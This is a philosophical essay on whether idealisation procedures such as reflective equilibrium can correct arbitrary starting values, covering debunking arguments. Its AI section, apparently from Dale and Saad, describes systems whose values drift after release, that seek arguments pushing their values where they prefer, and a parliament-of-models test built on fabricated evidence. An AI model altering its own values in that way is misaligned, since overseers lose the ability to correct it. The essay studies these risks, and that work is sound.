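# Idealised values and reflective equilibrium: can more coherent values correct an arbitrary start?

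## The question and the procedures it concerns

People get their values from evolution, upbringing and accident, and an AI system gets its values from training. Philosophers, and more recently researchers on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), have proposed several ways to improve on such a start. All of them are idealisation procedures, which turn a person's actual values into the values that person would have under better conditions, such as consistency, full information or long and calm reflection. People dispute how much these procedures can repair. A procedure that works on the values someone already has might correct the bad ones, or only make the whole set more coherent.

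In his Gifford lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen used himself as an example. He grew up in the communist movement, in the working-class Jewish part of Montreal, and became an uncompromising egalitarian. He knew that his conviction came from this upbringing, and that a childhood in the upper-middle-class Jewish part of the city might have left him with milder views that were no less justified. He then imagined an identical twin who was raised in a politically middle-of-the-road home and accepts limited inequality. Cohen admitted that discovering such a twin would disturb his confidence, even if the twin had no argument that he had not already heard.

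Cohen had in mind only beliefs that have already survived reflection, so the believer has already followed the obvious advice to think harder. He described twin sisters, separated at birth, one now a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic, who know each other's arguments and have learned the replies. They differ because of their upbringing, not because of their evidence or the quality of their reasoning. Someone who grew up believing that the earth is round is better off, since he can say that his grounds are overwhelming, even if a flat-earth family would have taught him otherwise. Cohen turned this into an argument that it is irrational to hold on to convictions like the sisters', because you lack good reason to believe one thing rather than its rival if you cannot justifiably think your grounds better than the other side's. He was not sure that the argument was sound, and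 Boot calls it fallacious in a reply also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*.

Whether or not Cohen was irrational, his egalitarianism may be mistaken, and it is unclear whether further reflection could correct it. That reflection would draw on his sense of fairness, his view of what the rich owe the poor and his judgment of which arguments are serious, all of which his childhood also helped shape.

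### Four ways to improve a set of values

The least ambitious procedure makes preferences consistent. Someone who prefers a job in Leeds to one in York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds would pay a little for each swap and end up with the same job and less money. Moral opinions can clash in a similar way. An egalitarian may think that inherited advantage is unjust, that parents may leave the family house to their children, and that the two cases do not differ in any way that matters. Consistency requires giving up at least one of these beliefs but does not settle which. The egalitarian could satisfy it by dropping the objection to inherited advantage just as well as by deciding that parents may not leave the house to their children.

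Reflective equilibrium involves more than consistency, and the idea began outside ethics. People justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and Nelson Goodman, in *The New Riddle of Induction*, asked what justifies the rules. He answered that the deductions people actually make and accept justify them. People amend a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman granted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous. He then said the same of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. On his account, good predictions fit the rules, and good rules fit the predictions people accept.

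John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, applied the same kind of mutual adjustment to justice. He starts from considered judgments, the moral judgments people make in conditions that favour judging well, such as calm, attention and knowledge of the facts. Some are very firm, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but he thinks people are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth. Rawls then describes an imaginary choice in which people settle the principles of their society without knowing their own class, talents or fortune. If the principles they would choose do not match the firm judgments, or give no guidance where judgment is unsure, he can change either the description of the choice or the judgments, since even the firm ones are only "provisional fixed points". Someone reaches reflective equilibrium when they have adjusted their judgments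 and principles to each other until they fit. The equilibrium is narrow if they use only these, and wide if they also use background theories, for instance from psychology or economics.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, illustrate how much room this leaves with an imaginary inquirer called Oona. She believes that hard work deserves a reward, that respect for people means not interfering with their economic choices, and that taxes should provide a good life for everyone. She also suspects that nobody has free will. She could reach a coherent view by dropping her beliefs about reward and non-interference and becoming, roughly, a utilitarian who supports redistribution to maximise total well-being. But she trusts her moral beliefs more than her doubts about free will, so she keeps versions of the beliefs about reward and non-interference, trims the claim about taxes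 and reaches a different coherent view, close to Rawls's.

Philosophers usually use "reflective equilibrium" to mean a provisional state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that the same person can reach different equilibria at different times, and Rawls doubted that anyone could ever survey all the principles and arguments that the ideal version calls for. Many writers on AI alignment use the term for an end point, the stable set of values that a person would hold after considering every argument there is. Such an end point requires much more than a provisional state does, and nobody has shown that a given person's judgments would settle at all as the arguments pile up, or that the order of the arguments wouldn't affect where they settled (philosophers call this effect path dependence). It is therefore safer to keep "reflective equilibrium" for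 the provisional state and call the end point a "final equilibrium".

The ideal adviser is a fully informed and rational version of a person, whose wishes for the actual person are supposed to determine that person's good. If someone wants a slice of cake but doesn't know that it contains almonds, to which he is allergic, his adviser would want him to leave it. What the adviser wants for the actual person can differ from what he would want for himself. An adviser who knows a city by heart doesn't need a map, but would want the actual person, who doesn't know the city, to carry one. In an abstract for a talk, the philosopher Dale Dorsey described the wider family of theories as holding that a person's good depends on what that person would desire with full information or full experience. He complained that both critics and defenders have missed how different the purposes of idealisation can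 be.

One of those jobs is to find out what is good, as a well-informed friend might. Idealising subjectivism gives idealisation a more radical job. It holds that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after idealisation, and that it is valuable *because* they would value it. The idealised person therefore could not have missed some further fact about what is valuable for them.

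Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Unlike an adviser, who serves one person, CEV has to serve a great many. It also doesn't require anyone to do the reflecting, because the AI predicts where reflection would lead and acts on that prediction.

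### The garbage in, garbage out objection

All four procedures start from values that people already hold. Critics sum up the trouble with this as "garbage in, garbage out". Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, describe it as the charge that the method has no principled reason to rely on some inputs rather than others, and they treat circularity as a separate objection. Kauppinen and Hirvelä set the argument out premise by premise. Their version concerns reflective equilibrium and justified belief. Widened to cover every idealisation procedure, and with the charge about inputs as a premise of its own, it runs:

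1. The values that come out of an idealisation procedure depend heavily on the values that went in.
2. Many of the values that went in are arbitrary: they come from processes that have nothing to do with whether those values are correct.
3. The procedure has no means of telling arbitrary values from sound ones, because it can check a person's values only against that person's other values.
4. If an outcome depends on arbitrary values that the procedure could not have picked out, nobody has reason to trust the outcome as correct.
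5. So the fact that an idealisation procedure produced some values gives nobody reason to trust them as correct.

Premise 1 would be false if people ended up with the same views whatever views they started with. There is little sign that reflective equilibrium leads to such agreement. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, whom Kauppinen and Hirvelä quote, think two people could hear all the same arguments, apply the method impeccably, and still hold substantially different moral views.

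Premise 2 draws on suspicions like Peter Singer's that our particular moral judgments may derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped a group to survive. Kauppinen and Hirvelä reply that calling an influence morally irrelevant already relies on some moral view. Evolution probably disposed people to think that pain is bad and that their family's survival is good. Both thoughts are very plausibly true, so at least some of evolution's influence was in roughly the right direction. The reply seems good to me as far as evolution goes.

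It is much weaker for the psychological findings, such as verdicts that shift with the wording of a case or with physical distance from the victim.

Premise 3 is too restrictive, since a person can also use facts about the world. Someone who learns that disgust sways her verdicts can discount the verdicts it produced, and wide reflective equilibrium allows this. But this only helps people who discover the influence. Kauppinen and Hirvelä concede that a naive subject could follow many versions of the method faithfully and keep the tainted judgments.

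Premise 4 depends heavily on initial credibility, the weight that a judgment deserves before anyone checks it against anything else. Mutual fit may add to the credibility that starting values already have, but it is hard to see what fit could add if they have none, as Richard Brandt suspected could be true even of firm convictions. The share of bad values matters too. Yuri Cath, again as reported by Kauppinen and Hirvelä, argues that one or two bad judgments among good ones will tend to drop out during adjustment, so a badly wrong result requires a whole set of them, and most likely bad background theories as well. This is only partly reassuring, because an intense political or religious upbringing tends to instill whole sets of convictions.

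### What "arbitrary" and "correct" can mean

A value may be arbitrary in the sense that whatever produced it would have done so whether or not the value was right. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as one that has shaped the belief but does not bear on its truth. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. For example, Elise's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her views on gay rights without bearing on whether they are true, but it does bear on beliefs about where she comes from. Vavova thinks an irrelevant influence is damaging only when learning about it amounts to evidence of error, as it does for someone who discovers that a hypnotist planted their belief that Portland is the capital of Maine.

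Often people call a value arbitrary only because it could easily have been different. Such values tend to be unconnected with the truth, but the two features can occur separately. Vavova mentions beliefs that were no accident, and perhaps even necessary, but still seem suspect. Conversely, the man who believes the earth is round could easily have had flat-earth parents, but this gives him no reason to doubt his belief. For some values, there may be nothing to get wrong. Kirwin observes that if one person likes vanilla ice cream and another likes peanut-butter-cup, it would be strange to insist that one of them has made a mistake. "Arbitrary starting value" usually covers both values that are unconnected with the truth and values that could easily have been different. The objection requires that a value be unconnected with the truth, and the fact that it could easily have been different is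 at most a clue that it is.

People sometimes disown a value when they learn where it came from. Oona sets aside her belief that the US economic system is unjust, partly because she suspects that she holds it out of envy. Cohen, in the Gifford Lectures, finds the origin of his egalitarianism disturbing but remains an egalitarian. A procedure that let people remove whatever values they disown would leave his conviction in place, however poorly it was connected with the truth.

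"Correct" is also ambiguous. Some people mean a truth that does not depend on anyone's attitudes, so that torture would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. The objection is strongest on this reading, because a person's opinions can fit together without matching anything outside them. Subjectivists, as Barry Stroud describes them in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, accept that people value some things above others but deny that anyone can be correct or incorrect in doing so, as they can be about facts. Another option is to define moral truth by coherence, so that torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong belongs to a coherent set of moral beliefs. Coherent moral beliefs are then true by definition, but, as Kauppinen and Hirvelä note, torture might be wrong for one person and not for another.

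Other people mean fidelity to the person's own deeper values. Rawls once described reflective equilibrium as a kind of psychology, a way of working out what moral conceptions people hold or would hold under suitable conditions. By this standard, Cohen's childhood is much less of a worry. If he cares most about equality, then that is what he values, however he came to value it. He can still go wrong, for instance by backing a policy that does nothing for the poor, or by taking his fondness for old songs and comrades to be a love of equality. When a person's values conflict, it is hard to say which are the deeper ones.

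Agreement among people is a different standard. The later Rawls hoped that followers of different religions and philosophies could each come, for their own reasons, to the same liberal principles, and CEV also relies on agreement. Looking for agreement helps with independent error, which varies at random from person to person, such as any error Cohen owed to his parents, since few people had the same upbringing. But it doesn't correct shared bias, which pushes many people's judgments the same way, so a bias that evolution gave to the whole species would remain.

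The same change of mind can count as a correction by one of these standards and not by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who also feels some pull from equality and liberty, but has little confidence in these ideas and no clear sense of what they involve. Suppose he notices the clash and resolves it by dropping the ideas he holds weakly. By the standard of his own deeper values, this may well be a correction, since his outlook now fits his firmest commitments. If people are in fact one another's equals, however, he has dropped the accurate part of his outlook. Whether he has moved towards agreement depends on whether he is supposed to agree with his party or with the wider public. He could also have become consistent by giving up the far-right commitments. That would have brought him nearer to the truth about equality, if there is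 one, but it would have gone against his own deeper values, unless the pull of equality went deeper than he knew.

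## Choosing and screening the starting judgments

Rawls lets people discard judgments in which they have little confidence before any adjusting begins. The man with far-right commitments felt only a weak pull towards equality, so he might never have had to weigh it against those commitments. The result can therefore depend a good deal on the first step, which is to decide which of a person's judgments to include and how much each counts.

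The philosopher David Lewis would not have screened the starting judgments. He held that intuitions are simply opinions, as are philosophical theories, and that a philosopher should try to bring them all into equilibrium. Most people who use the method follow Rawls instead and admit only considered judgments.

### Rawls's conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's main conditions for considered judgments are that the people making them have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach the right answer. Ability includes being reasonably well informed. Opportunity requires being in a fit state to judge, so not frightened or upset. Rawls takes the desire condition to exclude anyone who stands to gain or lose by the result.

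Each condition removes a familiar source of error. A juror who slept through the alibi evidence lacks information, a father who learned an hour ago that a car hit his child is too upset to judge what the driver deserves, and a landlord has a financial interest in whether rent control is considered fair. Their verdicts might well change if the juror heard the evidence, the father waited a month or the landlord sold the flats. Ignorance, haste and self-interest vary from person to person and from day to day, so better conditions reduce the errors these factors cause.

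A prejudice that a whole society holds calmly is harder to catch, because Rawls's conditions reduce independent error but not shared bias. A retired schoolmaster might live in a town where everyone has always believed that women should not own property. He has read widely, is in good spirits and has no wife or sister whose money he might get. He is quite certain of the belief and would say the same next year, as would his neighbours. His judgment meets all of Rawls's conditions. If it rested on a factual mistake, such as the belief that women cannot keep accounts, better information might change his mind, but the town's books and newspapers probably repeat the mistake.

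The conditions can also exclude good judgments. Ellis and McBrayer, stating the case for the critics, ask whether members of racial minorities should leave out their judgments about racial equality because they have an interest in it. In the imaginary town, a widow about to lose her house fails two conditions, since she is upset and stands to gain. A strict rule against self-interest would exclude her judgment and keep the schoolmaster's. A looser rule might exclude only judgments that people make *because* of their interests, but someone would have to identify those, and Rawls's conditions don't help with that.

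The rule about confidence has a similar fault. Joseph Raz objected that weakly held judgments will probably be dropped during the adjustment anyway, so there is no need to dismiss them beforehand. This seems right, since giving a weakly held judgment a low weight keeps it available in case a principle or argument later supports it, as might happen to the far-right man's half-formed ideas about equality.

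Some philosophers want stricter conditions on the starting judgments because, as Kelly and McGrath point out, even the judgment that random killing is morally required could meet Rawls's conditions. A modest rule would exclude judgments that are inconsistent or depend on factual error, and a more ambitious one would exclude every unjustified belief. Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly reject the ambitious rule because applying it requires already knowing which moral beliefs are justified, which is what they wanted to use the method to find out. They prefer to admit dubious judgments and deal with them later, when they can consider all the relevant theories. This is reasonable if they can identify the bad judgments at that stage.

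Philosophers also disagree about how much weight the starting judgments should keep during revision. Catherine Elgin presumes in their favour, because later beliefs may support one another only through a "judicious disregard" for awkward evidence. Michael DePaul gives them no priority, so somebody can undergo a moral conversion and discard most of what they started with. The schoolmaster is more likely to escape his upbringing under DePaul's version, but he would also be easier for a charismatic crank to win over.

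### Coherence without credibility

Richard Brandt objected that "no reason has been offered" for thinking that how strongly people hold a moral belief corresponds to how much belief it deserves. *Metoda refleksyjnej równowagi. Część II* (Szutta 2013), a Polish defence of reflective equilibrium, reconstructs his argument that coherence can't make up for a difference between the two. When two judgments conflict, people normally keep the one they are surer of. But they could follow the opposite rule and always keep the one they are less sure of, and they might well end up just as coherent. Suppose the schoolmaster believes that no woman should own property (confidence 0.9), that the widow next door manages her affairs competently (0.7), and that every adult who does so should be free to own property (0.6). These beliefs are inconsistent, but dropping any one of them would make the rest consistent.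 He would drop the principle about competent adults under the normal rule and his belief about women under the reversed one.

Nobody would recommend the reversed rule in general, even though it happens to do better here. Coherence can't explain what is wrong with it, because both rules produce it. The normal rule is better only if people's confidence is at least a rough guide to the truth, which is the initial credibility Brandt asked about.

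Other critics gave reasons to distrust moral judgments. R. M. Hare suspected that considered judgments may rest on prejudice. Peter Singer thinks that many moral judgments are emotional responses that evolved long ago to suit life in small groups, and that culture has since changed too fast for evolution to keep up. David Lyons argued more modestly that even an impartial judgment may express an arbitrary attachment that people in a society share.

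The philosopher Norman Daniels, who did most to develop Rawls's method, accepted part of this. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (Daniels 2010, first published in 1979), he observed that if a moral theory consists only of judgments and the principles that account for them, justifying it looks hopeless unless the judgments have some privileged status. He therefore widened the equilibrium to include background theories. He also compared moral judgments with observations in science. Scientists accept observation reports provisionally, build theories to fit them, and sometimes reject a report because it clashes with a well-supported theory. Daniels saw no reason to forbid this practice in ethics if it is respectable in physics.

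David Haslett thought that comparing moral judgments to scientific observations was too generous. Scientific theories predict new observations, so a scientist who goes from observation to theory and back has something new to check each time. Haslett called this process a spiral rather than a circle. We can also explain causally how eyes and instruments register what is in front of them, whereas he thought moral judgments only reflect upbringing, religion and culture.

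Szutta replies that moral theories are supposed to evaluate actions, not predict them, so a lack of predictions is no failure. He adds, following Daniels, that people sensibly trusted their eyes long before anyone could explain vision, and that every explanation of vision itself depends on observations. These replies show that a judgment can deserve trust before anyone has a theory of why, but they don't make moral judgment much like sight. Long before optics, people could discover that they had misjudged the width of a stream by trying to jump it, and they could check what they saw by touch. The schoolmaster has no such test for his belief about women. He can compare it with his neighbours' beliefs, but they learned theirs where he learned his. Szutta grants that the comparison achieves little unless the starting points in both fields deserve similar trust.

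Ellis and McBrayer try to supply that claim directly by appealing to phenomenal conservatism, the view that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it until you find a reason not to. On their view, people should start with all and only the moral claims that seem true to them. When claims conflict, people should keep the one that seems true more strongly, so a claim that seems true to degree 0.8 beats its denial at 0.6. If two inconsistent claims are equally strong and fit equally well with everything else, Ellis and McBrayer accept that choosing between them is arbitrary.

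This answers the charge that reflective equilibrium has no principled starting point, but it is less good as an answer to Brandt. The schoolmaster's belief seems true to him, and truer than the principle that would have helped the widow. Ellis and McBrayer concede that garbage may still go in if it looks all right to the person putting it in. They also say that scientists living in a computer simulation would have justified beliefs, so a belief can be justified in their sense even if it is completely disconnected from the facts. They may be right that the schoolmaster is justified in this sense, but that leaves open whether anyone should expect his conclusions to be correct. Elgin's practical defence, that the beliefs we hold do not generally frustrate our efforts, does not help much either, because the schoolmaster's belief frustrates only the widow's efforts.

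The remaining reply is that every method has to start somewhere. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgment of some kind. Ellis and McBrayer say the same about knowledge in general: any way of forming beliefs, including perception, needs either an endless series of further methods to back it up or a circular defence. This reply works well against a critic who claims to have a cleaner method. Brandt, for example, turned to a theory based on rational desire, but people's desires are shaped by the same childhoods as their moral judgments. However, the fact that we have to start from our moral judgments doesn't show that they are reliable.

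Daniels admitted that it would be good to have evidence that considered judgments are reliable. In the master's thesis *The Evidential Weight of Considered Moral Judgments*, Cloos (2009) complains that Daniels and others sidestepped the objection that such evidence is missing. Cloos tries to answer it by treating some moral intuitions as fallible foundations once they have passed a set of filters. Such filters must do more than Rawls's conditions, which concern only the circumstances in which someone makes a judgment. An obvious addition is a check on the judgment's history.

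### Screening by origin

A debunking argument claims that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has no connection with its truth. In Vavova's example, someone who learns that a hypnotist planted a belief has lost their reason to hold it, though it might still be true by coincidence. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain that evolutionary debunking arguments work the same way, with natural selection in place of the hypnotist.

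A little probability theory shows what is going on. Suppose you think a moral claim is as likely true as false, so its probability is 0.5, and then you notice that you are inclined to judge it true. How much should this inclination move you? It depends on how strongly you would have expected the inclination if the claim were true, compared with how strongly you would have expected it if the claim were false. Say that your upbringing would have given you the inclination with probability 0.9 in either case. By Bayes's rule, the new probability is

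(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5.

You have learned nothing about the claim. If the inclination would have arisen with probability 0.9 were the claim true but only 0.6 were it false, the result is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

This is a modest gain. If the upbringing were more likely to produce the inclination when the claim was *false*, the inclination would count against the claim. With 0.6 and 0.9 exchanged, the claim's probability falls to 0.4.

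By the same arithmetic, agreement adds support when people judge independently and are more likely to make the judgment if the claim is true. In the case that gave 0.6, the judgment multiplied the odds in favour of the claim by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If five people make such a judgment independently, they multiply the odds by 1.5^5, which raises them to about 7.6 to 1 and the probability to 0.88. If all five are repeating what the same teacher told them, their agreement counts as one judgment and the probability stays at 0.6. In the case that worried Brandt, where the judgment is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the multiplier is 1, and even five hundred agreeing people leave the probability at 0.5.

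Debunking a judgment therefore leaves you with the probability the claim had without it. In the example, that probability was 0.5 by stipulation, but in real cases the probability of a moral claim usually comes from other moral beliefs.

The best-known target of such screening is a pair of judgments about runaway trolleys. Many people think it permissible to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although this too would kill one person instead of five. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2001 that up-close cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. Singer explains this by arguing that our ancestors faced violence at close quarters for a very long time, while people have been able to divert trolleys for only a century or two, so we evolved a reaction to pushing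 someone but not to flipping a switch. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was already possible a million years ago.

If Singer is right about the history, people would recoil from pushing the man whether or not pushing was worse, so their recoil is weak evidence that it is. The emotion alone wouldn't show this, since people also react emotionally to torture and are not mistaken to. The argument also doesn't establish that pushing the man is right. Singer would still need the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which has a history of its own. And someone who objects to pushing will say they object because the pusher uses a man's body as a brake, however old the method is. Singer needs a moral view of his own to dismiss that objection.

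Dale and Saad list several other debunking arguments, each of which removes some values and leaves others to reason from. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, presumably because natural selection did little to favour an equal concern for strangers. Isaac Wiegman tries to debunk the value people place on retribution, and François Jaquet the belief that humans matter more than other animals, which he traces to tribalism.

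### Preferences adapted to deprivation

Screening by origin also seems the natural way to deal with adaptive preferences, which people form by coming to want only what they can get. For example, a woman who grew up where girls leave school at eleven may say sincerely that she never wanted more schooling. She is calm, she has nothing to gain by saying it, and her preferences may be consistent. A procedure that takes those preferences as given will classify her as well served.

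Her contentment is poor evidence about whether schooling would have been good for her. People often make peace with what they cannot change, and she would probably have done so whether or not she was missing something worthwhile. In terms of the earlier example, the chance that she would be content is close to 0.9 either way. It doesn't follow that she secretly wants an education or would have enjoyed one. Discounting her stated preference leaves the question open, and answering it requires other evidence, such as what women like her say after they have had the chance to study.

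But many good preferences have the same kind of history. A runner who loses the use of her legs may take up wheelchair racing and come to love it more than she ever loved running. Most people would call her adjustment wise and regret the other woman's, though neither would have formed her preference if she had had more options. The cases differ in that other people closed the school and could reopen it, and in that education seems to belong to a decent life in a way that no particular sport does. The history of the two preferences does not settle how much either difference matters, so anyone who discounts one preference and respects the other must rely on a view about justice or a good life.

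### When every value is suspect

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) gave the screening argument its most general form. Her target is realism, which she defines as the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. She begins with judgments that people in most times and places accept: that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, that we should repay kindness, and that someone who harms us deserves shunning or punishment. Creatures that behaved accordingly tended to leave more offspring, while any that thought kinship a reason to attack would soon have died out.

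She thinks evolution influenced the moral judgments people put into words indirectly, by acting on cruder tendencies rather than by making moral opinions genetic. One such tendency is a chimpanzee's apparent sense that a companion who groomed it has a claim on its help. Culture and reasoning matter too. But if people had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males might feel that circumstances called for killing another male's young, and females might hardly hold it against them. Their considered moral views would differ accordingly. She admits that the evolutionary story is speculative and asks what would follow if it were roughly correct.

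A realist has to say how this history relates to the independent truths. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat, which might arrive, but only by luck. Most of our value judgments would then probably be wrong.

Alternatively, the realist can say that evolution favoured people who grasped the truths about value. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. Judging that you should look after your children makes you look after them, so more of them survive. This explanation doesn't need the judgment to be true. Noticing a predator helps an animal avoid being eaten, but it is harder to see how noticing a moral truth would help anyone survive. Street's hypothesis also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders. Many now regard this tendency as a mistake,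 and an ability to detect moral truths would not explain it.

Street replies to the objection that people can correct for evolution's influence on their values by reflecting. She argues that reflecting on values means judging some of them in the light of others. If evolution contaminated all of a person's values, it also contaminated the ones used to examine the rest, so reflection relies on "contaminated tools" and cannot remove the contamination. This argument matters to every procedure that begins with a person's own values.

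So screening by origin has a limit. Singer can discount the footbridge judgment because he still trusts his judgment that five deaths are worse than one. Somebody who extends the same suspicion to every value has no basis left for deciding which values to discount, which to keep or what to put in place of those discounted. Dale and Saad argue that we can't avoid this problem by aiming at whatever the true moral theory recommends, because choosing that aim over others is itself a value judgment, which the general argument also covers.

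### Replies from realists and constructivists

Some realists defend the link between evolution and moral truth that Street rejects. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this link fail. Others try to do without it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that truths about reasons need no place in the causal order, and on that view evolution could not have tracked them. *Reason monolithism* (2023) accepts that Scanlon's view escapes the dilemma as Street stated it, but argues that the view faces another version of the dilemma.

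Another realist reply offers a third-factor explanation, which looks for something that explains both the judgments and their truth. Suppose that survival is, on the whole, good. Evolution leads creatures to value their survival, so it leads them to a true belief even though natural selection doesn't respond to whether the belief is true. Dale and Saad mention third-factor explanations among the things that bear on whether debunking succeeds. The weakness of this explanation is that it assumes survival is good, which is one of the judgments in question.

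Realists answer that a ban on using any suspect belief would undermine far more than ethics. According to *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which discusses Street's critics, Katia Vavova argues that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. A 2011 course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma*, sets out a related reply about reasons for belief. If Street's argument refutes realism about what we have reason to do, it apparently also refutes realism about what we have reason to *believe*, and many people find that much harder to accept. Street can explain why it is useful to notice a fire, but it is less clear that she can explain why it would be useful to grasp an independent truth about which evidence justifies which conclusion.

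Most of this dispute depends on whether people may use some of their moral beliefs to test others. If they may, a realist can use the beliefs that pain is bad and survival is valuable, along with some knowledge of psychology, to correct a bias against outsiders. Otherwise, the realist has no answer to Street, but no one can find out which values evolution distorted either. Dale and Saad think general debunking arguments are arguably the least plausible kind for a related reason: when an argument casts doubt on much of what someone believes, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to revise everything else. This policy is sensible, but the schoolmaster could also appeal to it.

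Street gives up the independent standard and prefers constructivism. In the simple version she describes, someone has a reason to do something if they would judge in reflective equilibrium that they have it. On this view, evolution cannot have led people away from the truth about value, because there is no truth about value apart from what their own attitudes imply. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette. Nobody worries that history has given us false beliefs about which fork to use, because with a different history the rules would have been different.

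Constructivism allows for mistakes, because a person can have a reason without knowing it if they would recognise it in equilibrium. Information about a value's origins can also matter. In an example from Dale and Saad, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give up the belief after learning certain facts about how it evolved. By the constructivist's standard the belief is then false, and evidence about its evolution is evidence against it. But the discovery counts only because of how this person would react to it. Someone who learned that their contempt for outsiders came from ancient competition between groups, and was unmoved, might have no mistake to correct. Constructivists answer the garbage in, garbage out objection by denying that all the starting values could be garbage, and they must accept what some people's values imply, including those of the coherent but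 repugnant characters Street discusses elsewhere.

Dale and Saad also doubt that constructivism is as safe from debunking as it looks. According to constructivism, moral truths depend on our attitudes, but the truth of constructivism itself is not usually thought to depend on them, so a debunker can ask whether evolution misled people about whether constructivism is true. And constructivists who want to preserve the ordinary idea that whole societies can be morally wrong may face the original debunking problem again.

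### What this means for aligning AI

Dale and Saad are mainly interested in AI. They say that alignment research had ignored debunking arguments but needs to address them, because highly capable systems will know about evolution and be able to construct such arguments themselves.

The problem arises whatever designers choose to align a system with. If they aim at what people would want if better informed, the system has to take account of any values that people would abandon on learning where those values came from. If the system instead combines many people's preferences, debunking might be a reason to leave out preferences that stem from hostility to outsiders. It might also be a reason to count the preferences of digital minds, if a bias inherited from ancestral life explains why people would exclude them. Debunking could also bear on which way of combining preferences is fair, since evolution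 may have shaped our ideas of fairness.

Training a system to handle debunking arguments is awkward whether designers try to shield it from them or expose it to them. Removing the relevant ideas from its training data is probably impossible, because they are scattered through so much of what people have written, and a system that noticed the gap might infer that somebody was hiding a good reason to change its values. If it first encounters debunking arguments after its release, its values may shift when nobody expects it. A system that accepted every such argument would soon have very strange values. Dale and Saad describe a subtler failure, in which a system correctly learns to distrust prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribalism, then discards the importance of friends and family for the same reason. A system might also seek out arguments that would push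 its values in a direction it already prefers.

They advise erring towards changing too little. They reason that responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding correctly will not make a dangerous system safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can make many mistakes so long as none destroys the future and each can eventually be put right. They therefore also want human overseers to be able to correct the system. This is persuasive as far as catastrophes go, but as the schoolmaster's town shows, a system that is slow to give up its starting values is also slow to give up the bad ones, and overseers who share its prejudices will not see that they need correcting.

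To put the advice into practice, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that misleads one member will probably not persuade the others, so a bad argument should usually lead to no action. In their illustration, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a defender of strict moral duties and a believer in common sense. The experimenter gives them fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin that debunks it. They then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. If the rule is unanimity, one vote against is enough to stop the parliament from acting. Dale and Saad present this as a test that someone could run, and they report no results. They acknowledge that the design suits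 only situations in which it is safe to do nothing for a while, which excludes driving on a motorway.

A parliament of this kind protects against errors that its members make independently. Three copies of one model have the same training, even if they play different roles, so they may well share their deepest mistakes. Dale and Saad also suggest using members with different designs and training data, which would be better. But these members would still have learned much of what they know about values from human writing, and a vote among them would not expose a prejudice that all of that writing contained.

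## Removing contradictions from preferences

People who have screened their values as well as they can will probably still find contradictions among those that remain. Someone who only removes contradictions ignores where their preferences came from and whether those preferences are any good.

Economists and philosophers usually call preferences "consistent" when they meet four conditions. The conditions cover lotteries as well as certain outcomes, because people often have to choose between chances of getting things.

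- Completeness: of any two options, you either prefer one or find them exactly equal. Someone who cannot compare life as a clarinettist with life as a lawyer, and still cannot when the lawyer's salary rises by £100, breaks this condition. If the two lives had been exactly equal, the £100 would have decided it.
- Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- Independence: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when everything else about the two lotteries is alike. If you would rather visit Rome than Paris, you would rather toss a coin for Rome or a toaster than for Paris or a toaster.
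- Continuity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, there is some lottery between A and C that you find exactly as good as B. A person who prefers two dollars to one, and one dollar to death, but would not risk death for the extra dollar at any odds, breaks this condition.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) explains that these four conditions together entail expected utility theory, at least for lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Anyone who meets them chooses as if they had given each outcome a number, its utility, and always picked the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

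Completeness differs from the other conditions because meeting it can mean adding preferences. The would-be clarinettist has to form a preference between the two lives, and the other conditions will often allow her to rank them either way.

### The money pump

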